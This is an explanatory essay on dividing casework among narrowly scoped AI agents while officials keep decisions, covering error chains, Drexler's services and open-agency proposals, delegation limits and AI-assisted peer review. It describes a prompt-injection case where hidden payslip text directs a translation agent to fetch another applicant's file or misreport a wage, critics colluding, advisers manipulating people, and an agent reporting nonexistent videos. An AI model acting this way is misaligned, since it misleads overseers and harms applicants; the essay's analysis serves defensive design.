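# Splitting a complex workflow among narrowly scoped AI agents while people keep the decisions: design principles and failure modes

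## Splitting a workflow among AI agents while people keep the decisions

A large language model (LLM) is a program that produces text in response to text. An AI *agent* is a language model that works towards a goal in several steps and can use tools, such as a database search or an e-mail account. Since about 2023, software developers have been building systems that divide one piece of work among several agents, each with a separate task. Organisations that use such systems for benefits, medicine or law often want people to keep making the important decisions. They have to work out where to divide the work and how to tell whether people are still making those decisions.

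A hypothetical city office gives hardship grants to residents who cannot pay their rent or repair a broken boiler. Applications arrive as forms with payslips and letters attached. One agent extracts the applicant's income, household size and arrears. Another finds the council rules that apply, and a third summarises the case on one page. An official reads the page, opens the full file if she wants to, and approves or refuses the grant. A last agent then drafts the letter to the applicant, and the official signs it.

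An agent's *scope* is the task, inputs, tools and permitted actions that the office assigns to it. The extraction agent can open the application it is working on but not bank records or other applicants' files. Engineers call this restriction *least privilege*, meaning that each part of a system gets only the access its task requires. A *handoff* is the point where one agent's output becomes the input of another agent or of a person. The official's desk is an *approval point*, because nothing proceeds until a named person decides.

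Her choice there is a *judgement* because it has consequences, there is no agreed way to check whether it is correct, and someone must answer for it. Deciding whether a man who lent his savings to his brother brought the hardship on himself takes judgement, unlike subtracting a rent of £900 from an income of £1,400. Weiss (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration*, treats judgement as the part of a person's know-how that is hardest, perhaps impossible, to put into instructions. If he is right, the office may be unable to write the official's job into a prompt even if it wanted to.

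Suppose the extraction agent reads a weekly wage as a monthly one. The rule-finding agent then looks up the wrong income band, the summary repeats the figure, and the official sees a page with no inconsistencies. This is *error propagation*, in which later steps treat an earlier mistake as fact. *Traceability* means being able to find afterwards which step, input and authority produced a result, so that someone investigating a complaint can find the misread payslip. *Boundary drift* occurs when an agent gradually comes to decide more than its scope allows. For example, the summarising agent starts to end its pages with "appears eligible", nobody objects, and some months later the official reads that line first. The drift comes partly from the agent's output and partly from the official's reliance on it. That reliance is an example of *automation bias*, people's tendency to accept a machine's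 output with less scrutiny than it needs.

### Fixed order or orchestrator

In the grant office, ordinary program code sets the order of the steps, and every application takes the same route. Anthropic's developer guide, *Building effective agents*, reserves the word "workflow" for such systems and "agent" for a model that directs its own process and chooses its own tools. In practice, usage is looser. *A Survey on Agent Workflow* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) adopts Anthropic's definition of an agent but also describes workflows in which every node is an agent. It instead distinguishes static workflows, which keep a fixed order, from dynamic ones, whose order changes with the agents' decisions.

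An *orchestrator* is an agent that divides a task, assigns the parts to other agents and combines their results. If an application to the grant office mentioned an eviction, an orchestrator might send another agent to search the court listings, even though nobody had planned that step. Anthropic recommends this design when the builder cannot predict the subtasks, as with a software change that might affect two files or twenty. For well-defined tasks it prefers a fixed workflow, which is more predictable and allows for "gates", pieces of code between steps that stop the process when something looks wrong. Hardship grant applications all use one form and fall under one set of rules, so a fixed order suits them. A fixed order also lets the official know what has been done to every file before it reaches her.

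Work can be split among agents without giving them authority over it. *Delegation* means handing over a task together with the authority to make choices in it. The office is only splitting the work when it has one agent find the rules and another write the summary. It delegates when it lets the rule-finding agent decide which of two conflicting rules applies, or lets an orchestrator skip the income check. The office could therefore delegate more authority to a single agent than to twenty.

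Weiss describes delegation as high autonomy within set boundaries, suitable for tasks that are self-contained and well understood. He argues that it leads people to disengage from how the output came about, and his remedy is to verify a selection of outputs and take authority back when they look wrong. This depends on a user who is expert enough to notice, and an office that has stopped training its officials to read full files may soon have no such user. Not everyone in the field regards the human role as permanent. Yu and colleagues describe full autonomy in real-world tasks as the ultimate goal of research on agent workflows.

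### Four stages, each with its own degree of automation

Engineers debated how much to automate long before language models. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides the work into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, selecting a decision, and carrying the decision out. A designer can automate each stage to a different degree, from fully manual to fully automatic. The paper gives a ten-point scale for the selection stage. At the lowest level, the machine offers no help. Near the middle, it suggests one option at one level, carries that option out if the person approves at the next, and at the level after that carries it out unless the person objects within a limited time. At the highest level, it acts and ignores the person.

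In the grant office, gathering is almost fully automatic, since one agent reads the forms and another finds the rules. Analysis is largely automatic too, because the summarising agent picks out the facts that seem to matter. Selection is manual. Carrying out the decision is partly automatic, since an agent drafts and the official signs. The council could change one stage without changing the others. It could have code pay every approved grant overnight, which would make the last stage fully automatic while the official still decided every case. Or it could keep a cashier for the payments and let an agent approve every claim under £100. People might describe either arrangement as having "a human in the loop", although in the second no human decides the small claims.

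The model has a limit because, as Parasuraman and colleagues themselves noted, automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it. Once agents gather and analyse the information, the official bases her decision on a page of their output instead of the full file.

### Judgement inside the support steps

The official's decision can depend on what the summary includes. An applicant might write in the free-text box that she left a violent partner in March. If the summary covers only income, rent and arrears, the official can't take this into account unless she opens the file.

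Framing can influence a decision even when the relevant facts reach the official. "Has missed four rent payments" and "paid in full for six years until redundancy" can both be true of one tenant, but they encourage different decisions. If an agent marks some cases for close reading, the official will read those in full and skim the others, so she will miss a problem buried in an unmarked case. Even the order of the steps can influence the decision. If the office ran the letter-drafting agent before the decision, the official would find a finished refusal on her desk, and disagreeing with it would take more work than signing it.

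Britain's Home Office has piloted a similar division of labour for asylum claims, in which AI tools summarise information and an official decides the claim. *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) covers two tools, one that summarises transcripts of asylum interviews and one that finds and summarises policy information about countries of origin. According to a minister's written answer to Parliament from March 2026, in Parallel Parliament's *Asylum* (2026), the tools saved 23 minutes, or 32%, on reviewing a transcript and 37 minutes per case on policy research. The pilot of the transcript tool included 334 cases with the tool and 95 without it.

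In another answer on Parallel Parliament, from April 2026, the minister Alex Norris wrote that decision-makers cannot use the summary tool to decide a claim, since it is an aid to casework. Lawyers who worked with the Open Rights Group, a campaigning organisation, stressed in a legal opinion that both tools create new text for the decision-maker to consider, whereas an index would only organise the existing sources, the immigration-law site EIN reports. The minister and the lawyers can both be right, because an official makes every decision but bases it on material that a model has already selected and reworded.

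SOAS's *The use of AI in the UK asylum system*, a notice for an event on the subject, reports that the Home Office's evaluation found nearly one in ten summaries so flawed that they had to be removed. According to a ministerial answer on Parallel Parliament, technical specialists reviewed all the summaries for accuracy, so the pilot had a check at the handoff, and it found many problems. It is unclear whether a ministry would keep paying specialists to read every summary in routine use, since their reading takes up some of the time saved.

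An accuracy check may also miss differences in framing. *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care* (Rickman, 2025) tested whether models summarise the same care records differently for men and women. The test used real notes on 617 people and produced 29,616 pairs of summaries, according to Technology Magazine's *Gender Biases in Google's AI Compromise Healthcare, LSE Says*. In one pair, Google's Gemma model described an 84-year-old man as having "a complex medical history, no care package and poor mobility". When the same notes were about a woman, it wrote that "despite her limitations, she is independent". A reviewer who compared each sentence with the notes might well pass both summaries, but a care manager who allocates help by need would probably rank the man higher.

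Meta's Llama 3 showed no gender difference on any of Rickman's measures, so the fault is not common to all language models. The British research funder NIHR notes that both models date from 2024, so the results can't be assumed to apply to current models. The study also measured only the summaries and did not track the care that people received. Still, it shows that the choice of summarising model can bias the evidence an official sees without changing her formal powers.

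### One job per agent

One capable model could read the form, find the rules and write the letter in a single go. Builders who split the work among four agents tend to justify it with the single-responsibility principle from software design, under which a function or module should do one thing and so have one reason to change. When the council redesigns its application form, the office changes only the extraction agent. It can also test the rule-finding agent on a hundred old cases with known answers, replace it with a better model, or deny it the applicants' names. *Design principles*, guidance from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, argues more generally that an agent with one purpose and documented limits and powers is easier to test, protect and replace than one large agent that does everything. AWS sells the computing on which such systems run, and the page gives no test results for its principles.

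*A Practical Guide for Designing, Developing, and Deploying Production-Grade Agentic AI Workflows* (Bandara, Gore and colleagues, 2025) provides some practical evidence from a system that turns news articles into podcasts and videos. One early agent had two tools, one to extract the text of a web page and one to store that text for audit. It often used only one, used them in the wrong order, or used neither, especially when the input was long. The team replaced it with two agents that had one tool each, and the missed calls stopped. Another agent had to write structured instructions for a video and then generate the video, but it sometimes gave file locations and progress reports for videos that did not exist. The team kept an agent to write the instructions and used ordinary code to generate the video. They also ended up publishing the finished files without an agent.

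This is one team's account of its own pipeline. Two of the three repairs worked by taking a job away from the model entirely, which supports using fewer agents at least as much as using smaller ones. Bandara and colleagues also warn that unnecessary layers and splitting work too finely make a system brittle. By this reasoning, the grant office would not need an agent to calculate and pay the sum.

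Splitting a workflow has a drawback even when every part works. Weiss argues that isolating a part makes it more efficient but risks its fit with the whole task. Suppose the letter-drafting agent sees only the decision, the reason for it and the names on the form. It writes a correct and courteous refusal, but addresses it jointly to a widow and the husband whose death caused the hardship. The death was mentioned in the summary, which the agent wasn't given because it was thought not to need it. Least privilege makes such failures more likely, because limiting what an agent can read also removes context. Weiss recommends reviewing each part against the goal of the whole. Anthropic reports a similar need in programming, where automated tests can confirm that code works but human reviewers still have to check whether it suits the wider system.

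### The arithmetic of unchecked chains

A chain of steps produces a correct result only if every step is correct. If each of *n* steps is right with probability *p*, errors are independent and nobody catches them, the whole chain is right with probability *p*ⁿ. Four agents that are each right 95% of the time therefore produce a correct result 81% of the time. Adding a fifth with the same accuracy, say to translate forms that arrive in other languages, lowers that to 77%, so about 226 of 1,000 applications would contain at least one mistake. Even with 99% accuracy at each step, a chain of 100 steps is right only 37% of the time.

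These figures depend heavily on both conditions. If all five agents fail on the same 5% of applications, say the handwritten ones, the chain is right 95% of the time. If no two agents fail on the same application, it is right 75% of the time. For five steps, the figure that assumes independent errors is therefore close to the worst case. For 100 steps at 99% accuracy each, the two extremes are 99% and zero, so the formula is more a reference point than a forecast.

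The same calculation can be used to test whether splitting is worthwhile. According to Anthropic, chaining is meant to raise accuracy by making each step an easier task, though it takes more time. Suppose one agent doing the whole grant file gets it right 80% of the time. Five agents in a row, under the same two conditions, match that only if each reaches 95.6%. If the easier steps raise each agent's accuracy only to 94%, the chain gets about 73% of files right, which is worse than using one agent.

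Catching errors between steps makes the whole workflow considerably more reliable. If a check after each step finds and repairs half of the mistakes, a step that succeeds 95% of the time becomes one that succeeds 97.5% of the time, and five of them all succeed 88% of the time. Another option is to run a step several times and take a vote. Both methods need something to compare the output with, which is easy to find for an income figure but much harder for a summary that leaves out the violent partner.

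## Two proposals for bounded agents, and how authority passes down a chain

Where no reference answer exists, a builder can still have one system criticise what another has written. K. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, has made two proposals that rely on this. Much of the older writing on AI safety describes a hypothetical single superintelligent system that makes its own plans, carries them out and resists any attempt to change its goal. Drexler (2019) argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* that developers have little practical reason to build such a system, because a collection of separate services could do the same work.

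A service in his sense performs a bounded task with bounded time and resources. Machine translation, one of his main examples, is a bounded task even though it can require broad knowledge. A translation program needs some chemistry to translate a chemistry textbook well, and some history or slang for other texts, but all it does is turn one text into another. Developers can combine services to do broad work and build services that develop further services, so the collection could become very capable without any part of it pursuing an open-ended goal.

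Drexler sketches how this might work in engineering design. One component talks to the client and turns her wishes into an informal description, and another turns that description into a technical specification. Others generate candidate designs, simulate them and score them, and the client revises her wishes when she sees the results. Drexler points out that a single general system would also have to do all of this, but inside one opaque process.

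### Inspection at the boundaries

Drexler accepts that neural networks are opaque and may remain so. He argues that engineers can still inspect a system by controlling what goes into each component and recording what comes out, without understanding its insides. "A component cannot transfer information that it does not have," he writes, and this holds however it encodes its messages. If the grant office never gives the rule-finding agent an applicant's name, no later agent can learn the name from it. Inference weakens this guarantee somewhat, because a postcode and a household of eleven may be enough to identify a family.

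Observers can also learn something about a system from the services it uses. In Drexler's example, a system that organises food production has ordinary reasons to use cooking and delivery services, but a request to a service that synthesises neurotoxins should trigger a warning. The grant office could likewise notice if its summarising agent opened council tax records. Such monitoring shows what an agent consulted, but little about how fairly it used the material. For example, the access records for the summaries in which Rickman found a gender bias would have looked normal.

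### Proposers, critics and the person who chooses

In a later essay, *The Open Agency Model*, Drexler adapted the idea to language models. Some models generate several different plans in response to a prompt. Others compare and criticise the plans to help people select one, and task-focused agents then carry it out in small steps under a budget and a schedule. Separate monitors report on progress so that people can revise the plan. The goal is part of a prompt, so people can change it by writing another prompt. The planning models must write down their plans so that other components can act on them, and people can usually read them too. Drexler attaches caveats to this readability and suggests rejecting any poorly explained plan.

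He separates roles without limiting ability, and one large model could in principle fill every role. He sees no harm in using a single agent to drive a car or play a board game. He treats building a factory or developing a drug differently because organisations already separate planning, management and auditing in such work so that they can hold people to account.

In the grant office, one agent might set out the cases for paying in full, paying only the rent arrears, and refusing. A critic would look for what each case leaves out, and the official would choose. Whether the critic helps depends heavily on what it can read. It could find the sentence about the violent partner only if it had access to the whole application, because the summary omits it.

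Drexler also worried about advisers that manipulate the person they advise. Write *p* for the probability that the official follows a recommendation, *V* for the expected result if she does and *W* for the expected result if she doesn't. An adviser that developers train on the overall result has an expected score of

*pV* + (1 − *p*)*W*.

Whenever *V* is larger than *W*, the adviser can raise its score by raising *p*, perhaps by playing down a risk. Drexler's remedy is to score the advice on *V* alone, the result if she accepts it. The score then no longer depends on *p*, so the adviser gains nothing by persuading her.

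An office would find this difficult to implement because it learns how a grant worked out only if the official approved it. If the office scored the adviser on the average result of approved grants, the adviser could raise its score by making risky cases sound so bad that the official refused them. Drexler himself expects that competition between developers will often favour advice that appeals to people over advice that serves them.

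### Why collusion is fragile, and what the remedy costs

Critics are useless if they cover for the system they are supposed to criticise. Drexler argues that such collusion is easier when there are few systems, they resemble one another, they meet repeatedly and can observe each other's actions, and the deception can succeed even if some refuse to join. A designer can reverse all of these conditions by using many different critics, giving each only the information its task needs, starting each one with no memory of earlier cases, and letting a single objection stop a plan. A deception would then need every critic to take part, and they would have no opportunity to arrange it. Drexler adds that builders have good reasons to make most of these choices anyway, since diverse critics also catch more ordinary mistakes.

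Suppose each critic catches half of the bad plans and their failures are independent. Five critics together would miss one bad plan in 32, or about 3%. If all five run on the same model and share its blind spots, they could miss half, even without colluding. Shared blind spots are probably a more pressing danger than collusion for a grant office, which will be tempted to buy one model and run it in five roles. Drexler's remark that one model could fill every role is hard to reconcile with his reliance on diversity among critics.

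Giving every critic a veto also blocks many good plans. If each critic wrongly objects to 10% of good plans, again independently, only 59% of good plans get past all five. In the grant office, the official whose time the agents were supposed to save has to review the rest.

Drexler also does not claim that safe components always make a safe system. He warns that connected services could develop unintended agent-like behaviour, and he sees no clear boundary between agents and other systems. He leaves the conditions for preventing such behaviour to further study.

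### Ngo's objections

AI researcher Richard Ngo discussed the services model with Drexler at length and revised his summary after Drexler commented on early drafts. Ngo agrees in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019) that narrow services may replace people in most intellectually difficult jobs well before anyone builds a single superhuman system. He mainly objects that powerful services are hard to make safe one by one, and that weak services are hard to combine into anything that can compete with a unified agent.

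He doubts that complex tasks divide neatly. His example is the post he was writing, which required him to keep in mind an overall impression of Drexler's ideas, formed through conversation and reading and revised as he wrote. He could not see how one service would hold that understanding while another wrote the post. He objects only to modules whose jobs and connections people must specify, or at least understand, because systems that learn their own internal organisation tend to perform better.

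*Reframing Superintelligence* contains a partial answer. Drexler grants that training a system as a whole works well for a single task, but he doubts that it is the best way to get both witty conversation and skilful driving from one machine. A system that learns only from roads may never learn how children chase balls, which is easy to see in a playground. Since the report appeared in 2019, general-purpose language models have taken over many jobs that used to need separate systems, which supports Ngo's view. The open agency model fits this change better than the report does, because it separates roles without needing narrow systems to fill them.

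In the grant office, Ngo's doubt applies most to the official's own work. The official may sense from a whole file that an applicant is hiding something out of shame. If one agent reads only the payslips and another only the letters, neither can form that impression.

Ngo also expects strong pressure to remove people. Once a chief executive cannot improve on the strategy one AI system recommends or on how another carries it out, the company has no reason to keep her and may end up with a consolidated system whose goal is to maximise shareholder value. Ngo reports that Drexler agrees this would be dangerous and considers it more relevant than other threats.

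Drexler nonetheless argues that people can keep the strategic decisions without losing out to competitors. A system that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options, and strategy, unlike missile defence or high-speed trading, usually leaves time to choose among them. Even under pressure, he writes, a decision maker could scan the options and make "a quick, gut choice". This argument seems much more convincing for a government that settles its defence policy every few years than for an official who handles forty files a day. If she made gut choices from a list, she would keep her authority but exercise little judgement, and the council could reasonably question whether it still needed to employ her.

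Drexler also separates *participation*, in which a person acts inside the process, from *guidance*, which sets its objectives, and *monitoring*, which watches for trouble. A council could remove her and still claim human oversight by letting an agent decide the grants while managers set the policy and auditors sampled the results. Drexler argues for dropping participation only in basic AI research, whose outputs don't affect the world directly. He expects many applications to need extensive human involvement.

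Ngo's remaining worry is the overseer, the system that combines the others. To assemble services for any task, it needs a broad understanding of the world and the ability to follow long plans. If it also has goals of its own, it can use the services to pursue them. Ngo guesses that Drexler would divide the overseer into bounded services too, which would return them to their disagreement about whether such a division can compete. An office with a fixed order of steps avoids this problem because ordinary code combines the services, but it faces the problem once it adds an orchestrator.

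### How much to hand over

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a proposal from Google DeepMind, defines intelligent delegation as a series of decisions about who does a task, which also transfer authority, responsibility and accountability. It requires the parties to specify roles and boundaries, make the intent clear and have some way to establish trust. The definition covers people delegating to agents, agents delegating to other agents, and agents delegating to people.

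The proposal describes tasks by eleven features, several of which affect how much freedom an agent should have. *Verifiability* is how easily someone can check the result. The grant office can check a total of rent arrears in a minute, so it has little need to trust the agent that produced the figure. *Reversibility* is how far someone can undo the effects. A draft letter does no harm until someone sends it, but an e-mail to the landlord may start a dispute that no correction will end. *Criticality* is how severe a failure would be. A refusal that leads to an eviction is much more serious than a misspelt street name.

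*Subjectivity* is the extent to which success depends on preferences or values rather than facts. For highly subjective tasks, Tomašev and colleagues would have a person specify the values and give repeated feedback. Finally, *contextuality* is how much background information a task requires and how sensitive that information is. An agent that needs the applicant's medical history to help her exposes more of her private information if something goes wrong. But withholding background information can lead to mistakes like the letter to the widow.

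A task can be easy to verify but hard to reverse, such as paying an approved grant. Code could compare the amount and account number with the approval before the money leaves, so an agent would need no discretion. Deciding whether hardship was self-inflicted is hard to verify. An appeal can formally reverse that decision, but the family may have lost its home by the time the appeal succeeds.

The office can also use verifiability to decide where to divide the work. "Assess this applicant's finances" is too vague to check, but the office can split it into monthly income, rent due and arrears, each of which a document can confirm. It can keep splitting until checking every part prevents enough mistakes to justify the effort. Some judgments will remain that further splitting doesn't make checkable. For example, the office can list every fact that bears on whether a man was reckless to lend his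 savings to his brother, but someone must still weigh those facts.

People can check only a limited amount of work. In management research, *span of control* means the number of workers one manager can supervise effectively. Tomašev and colleagues want to know how many AI agents an expert can oversee without excessive fatigue and with an acceptably low error rate. They expect the answer to vary with the goal and the field. Suppose the official has six hours for forty files, and needs five minutes to read a summary and thirty to read a full file. The summaries take 200 minutes. In the remaining 160, she can read five files in full, and she decides the other 35 on the summary alone. If the council adds agents and sends her sixty files, the summaries take five hours and she has time to read only two files in full.

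At that point the grant official may in effect be working for the orchestrator. If it chooses which files she sees, in what order and with what deadline, it is delegating to her, even though she still signs every decision. Tomašev and colleagues note that software at ride-hailing and logistics companies already assigns tasks to workers and measures their performance, and they cite research that links such systems with stress and worse jobs.

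### Agents that comply without question

People who accept someone's authority carry out a range of instructions without examining them. Organisation theorists call this range the *zone of indifference*. According to Tomašev and colleagues, safety training and system instructions set this zone for current AI agents, which comply with any request that doesn't trigger a hard violation. When A instructs B and B instructs C, a small misunderstanding can therefore pass down the chain unquestioned.

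Suppose the official wants to know whether anyone is looking after an applicant, and asks the orchestrator to check whether she has other support. The orchestrator tells the extraction agent to find money she receives from other people. The extraction agent tells a third agent to list all incoming transfers as income. The applicant's sister has lent her £200 for the boiler, and the loan now counts as income and puts her over the limit, even though all three requests were permissible and all three agents complied.

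Tomašev and colleagues propose that agents should notice when a permitted request is ambiguous in its context, and question it or ask a person to verify it. The third agent might have asked whether a loan counts. But asking about every transfer uses up the official's six hours, and an agent that rarely asks gives little protection. The right threshold has to be found partly by testing, and it depends on how many other agents are asking.

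A related difficulty is the *authority gradient*, a term from aviation for a gap in rank or experience so large that it impedes communication. A junior pilot, for example, may notice a mistake and keep quiet. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that an AI agent may be similarly reluctant to challenge a request because it tends to please and to follow instructions. Yet they also call for steeper authority gradients when a task is irreversible. The two positions are compatible only if the office separates the power to act from the freedom to object. For example, an agent that prepares payments should have very little power over money but should always be able to stop and ask.

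### Authority that can only shrink

A system can at least prevent agents from gaining powers as they pass work along. *Overlaying Governance* (Ibrahim and Li, 2026), a framework from a Huawei research centre, requires scope to narrow progressively along a chain of delegations, a property that security engineers call *attenuation*. An agent can pass on some or all of its own authority, but no more than that.

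Suppose the official hands a case to an orchestrator, which gives the income check to the extraction agent. One payslip is in Polish, so the extraction agent brings in a translation agent. The office might set their authority as follows.

| | May read | May do | Expires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official | All files in her caseload | Record facts, request papers, approve or refuse | When she leaves the post |
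| Orchestrator | One applicant's file | Record facts, request papers | When she decides the case |
| Extraction agent | Payslips and bank letters in that file | Record income | At five o'clock, or earlier if the case closes |
| Translation agent | One payslip | Return a translation | After ten minutes, or earlier if the case closes |

Write *A*₀ for the official's authority and *A*₁, *A*₂ and *A*₃ for what each agent receives in turn. The rule is then

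*A*₃ ⊆ *A*₂ ⊆ *A*₁ ⊆ *A*₀,

where ⊆ means "contains nothing outside". No agent in the chain can approve a grant, because the official never passed that power to the orchestrator. The office also has to check the rule at the moment of each action. An action should go ahead only if it falls within all four sets as they stand at that time. If the official closes the case at noon, *A*₁ becomes empty and the agents further down lose their authority with it, even though the extraction agent's own deadline was five o'clock.

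Ibrahim and Li argue that the usual technology, OAuth, handles this poorly. OAuth is a widely used standard that lets a person give an application access to, say, her calendar without sharing her password. The application receives a token, a digital pass that lists what it may do. The token's contents stay fixed once a server has issued it, and a chain of agents needs several tokens nested inside one another. Agents also come up with actions that nobody listed in advance. The framework therefore limits which resources an agent can touch, so that an agent might edit proposals but not budgets. It also treats each delegation as a condition that the system checks whenever the agent acts. Each agent has its own identity and may act only under a user's delegation, and the organisation's existing access rules still apply.

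The separate identity matters if the translation agent also works for the council's fraud team and can open fraud records in that role. Both permissions are legitimate, but if the agent used its fraud access while translating the payslip, it would be working on the grant case with a power that the official may never have had. The system has to track which chain of delegation each action belongs to, as well as which agent is acting.

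These limits would help against *prompt injection*, in which someone hides instructions in a document that an agent reads. A payslip might contain invisible text telling the translation agent to fetch another applicant's file. The agent may well try, but the access system would refuse. Ibrahim and Li favour such fixed checks over instructions in a prompt, which they don't consider reliable once an agent has powerful tools. They support the framework with formal proofs and with speed tests on large synthetic sets of permissions. This evidence covers only the checks and their speed, and real agents working under them could still cause trouble in other ways.

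The hidden text could, for example, tell the translation agent to report a wage of £900 instead of £1,900. The agent is allowed to return translations, so its permissions would not prevent this. Agents further down the chain have less authority, but their results can become more important as they are passed back up. The translation agent has the least power in the office, yet the wage it reports may decide the case. The request about other support would also have passed every check, because each agent had access to the bank letters and only the meaning of the question had changed.

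### Who stands behind the chain

Someone must first grant an agent its authority. Ferreira (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, a theoretical paper without experiments, calls this grant a *mandate*, a revocable authorisation that states what an agent may do on someone's behalf. The *principal* is the person or organisation the agent acts for. A *delegator* assigns a task, and in a chain the immediate delegator may not be the principal. The *owner* keeps the agent running and can shut it down.

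On this account, the council is the principal in the grant office. The official is the orchestrator's delegator, and the orchestrator is the extraction agent's delegator. A software company may own all the agents. The council can end the agents' right to act for it by revoking the mandate, while the company can switch them off. A council that wants to be able to stop a faulty agent at the weekend should find out beforehand which of these powers it holds.

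While a mandate is in force, the principal is answerable for what agents do under it. A refused applicant would therefore complain to the council, without having to work out which agent had misled which. That rule is sensible for her but less helpful inside the council, where the official may say she relied on the summary, the manager may say he relied on the official, and the company may say its agents did what the council had configured them to do.

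### What a log can explain

There is a strong case for keeping detailed records. Ibrahim and Li argue that preventing all misuse is impractical when agents choose their tools and partners as they work, so an organisation needs to detect misuse and investigate it afterwards. An investigator with a record of every handoff could find the misread wage in minutes, but if a single agent had done everything internally, she would have only an application and a letter to work from.

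A log entry for "extraction agent, version 3" does not reliably identify which agent acted if somebody has quietly replaced the model behind that name. In *Who is the 'I' in AI?*, Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026) propose tying an agent's identity to a digital fingerprint of its model, its measured behaviour, a cryptographic key and a time-limited authorisation from a human. The threats they want to counter include owners who deny responsibility for their agents, and agents that exceed a budget or continue after their time has run out. They designed the scheme for open markets with no trusted intermediary between people and agents. A council that runs its own systems could manage with something simpler, but it would still want a record of which model it was running at any given time.

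A secure record of this kind can prove that the official authorised a step, but not that she understood what she was authorising. The time between opening a page and approving it gives some indication. Approval after eight seconds, for example, would suggest that she might not have understood it.

It is harder to find out why an agent produced a result. The log might contain the file the summarising agent read and the page it wrote, but not why it left out the violent partner. An investigator can ask the agent for its reasons, but the answer is also generated text and may not describe what happened. She learns more by changing the input and running the step again, which she can't do with the official, who now knows how the case turned out. If the partner appears in the summary once the applicant's statement moves from the free-text box to the top of the form, the layout probably mattered.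 She would need to run each version several times, because a language model can give different outputs for the same input.

A workflow can produce a bad result even when every agent does its task correctly. Suppose a woman normally earns £1,400 a month, but her March payslip shows £2,100 because it includes £700 of back pay. The extraction agent correctly records £2,100 for March. The rule-finding agent correctly reports a limit of £1,800 in the month of application. The summary correctly states that she is over the limit, and the official refuses the grant. The council's rules allow discretion when a month is unusual, but no agent was assigned to check whether March was unusual.

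The official might have approved the grant if the extraction agent had listed the back pay separately, if the rule-finding agent had returned the clause on discretion, or if the summary had included February. The log gives the investigator no basis for treating one omission as more of a cause than the others. All three agents stayed within their scope. The gap came from the person who drew up the scopes, perhaps a year earlier, and the case record does not mention that person.

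The office could keep a history of the scopes, recording who approved each change and why. It could also search many cases together, since a hundred refusals in months with back pay would show a pattern that one file can't. Both measures need someone with the authority to redraw the division of work, and the official at the end of the chain usually lacks that authority.

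## Peer review: AI feedback at ICLR 2025 and AI reviews at AAAI-26

Two large AI conferences have split the work of judging papers between language models and people, and one gave the models a role closer to the decision than the other did. At such conferences, a few researchers review and score each submitted paper. More senior researchers, often called *area chairs*, weigh the reviews and recommend which papers to accept. Programme chairs run the process.

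Deciding whether to accept a paper is a judgement, because the decision affects careers and nobody has a list of the right answers. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2014 experiment in which two independent NeurIPS committees reached different decisions on about 25% of papers.

The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) received 11,603 submissions for 2025, 61% more than the year before, and authors at AI conferences were increasingly complaining about short, vague reviews. *Assisting ICLR 2025 reviewers with feedback* (Zou, 2024) announced an agent that would comment on the reviews to make them more useful to authors. A year later, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) gave every paper under full review at its 2026 conference a complete review written by AI. ICLR's AI feedback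 went to the reviewer, who could ignore it, while AAAI's AI reviews also went to the people who decided on the paper.

### The ICLR pipeline

Its builders call the ICLR system the Review Feedback Agent. By Anthropic's definition it is a workflow, since ordinary code runs five calls to a language model in a fixed order. An hour after a reviewer submits a review, which leaves time to correct typing errors, the code sends the text of the paper and the review through these steps:

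1. Two *actors* work in parallel. Each drafts feedback on comments that fail a checklist. The checklist covers requests for something the paper already contains, vague or unjustified criticism, claims that a paper lacks novelty without any reference to earlier work, and personal attacks.
2. An *aggregator* merges the two lists and keeps the better version where they overlap.
3. A *critic* compares every quotation and factual claim with the paper. It corrects or removes false feedback and deletes anything trivial or merely flattering.
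4. A *formatter* sets out each remaining item as a pair, with the reviewer's comment followed by the feedback on it.

All five calls used Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The builders first tried a single call, but it could not both write good feedback and format it correctly. They used two actors to get more varied suggestions.

The feedback then had to pass four reliability tests, which also ran on a language model. It had to address the reviewer rather than the paper's authors, add something to the original comment, have the right format, and do more than praise the reviewer. If it failed any test, the whole pipeline ran once more. If the new feedback also failed, the reviewer received none. This happened with 829 reviews, fewer than 4% of those due to receive feedback.

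None of the four tests checks whether the feedback is true. The protection against hallucination (language models making things up) came from the critic and a strict rule for the actors, although Thakkar and colleagues present the tests as providing it. An actor could correct a reviewer's misunderstanding only if it was certain of the mistake and could quote the relevant passage word for word. The agent therefore rarely corrected misunderstandings, although that was one of its three purposes. The vast majority of its feedback asked reviewers to make vague comments more specific, which is less risky because such requests make few claims about the paper.

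The agent never received the reviewer's scores and was instructed to ignore comments about ratings. It was supposed to improve the points a reviewer had already made, not add new ones. It could not edit the review, and it commented only once, with no conversation afterwards. Only the reviewer and the programme chairs could see the feedback, so an area chair weighing the paper did not know what the agent had suggested.

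These limits differ in strength. The agent never received the scores, so it could not pass them on. This is the kind of guarantee Drexler had in mind, although a harsh review gives a fair idea of its score. The agent also had no means of changing a review. But only a prompt's wording stopped it from adding its own criticisms.

### Three comments and their revisions

One reviewer asked, "How is the performance on Llama?", meaning Meta's family of language models. The paper already had a table of results for one of them, Llama 2-7B. An actor that found the table would match the comment to the checklist item on requests for something already in the paper. If both actors found it, the aggregator would keep the better wording. The critic would check that the table held those results, and the formatter would pair the comment with the feedback. The pair would pass the four tests because the feedback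 addresses the reviewer and adds information.

In the feedback that was sent, the reviewer was referred to the table, asked whether it answered the question, and invited to say what was missing if it did not. The feedback did not quote the paper, although the actors' instructions required a quotation, and none of the four tests checks for one either.

The reviewer changed the question to "How is the performance on Llama3 with the alpaca dataset?" The agent had mentioned neither Llama 3 nor the dataset, so the reviewer added both. The authors now know exactly what the reviewer wants, but they may have to run another experiment to provide it. The reviewer may have meant this from the start, or may have looked for a new objection after learning that the paper had dealt with the old one.

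In another case, a reviewer criticised a paper for testing its method only on image classification and not on tasks such as object detection. The agent suggested asking the authors how they might extend the method and wrote two sample questions, which the reviewer pasted into the review word for word. The agent had followed its instructions, since the criticism was the reviewer's, but it had written most of the comment that the authors then had to answer. Another reviewer did much more work. When the agent asked why a mathematical assumption was a problem, the reviewer cited two earlier works that go beyond it and pointed to the relevant appendix.

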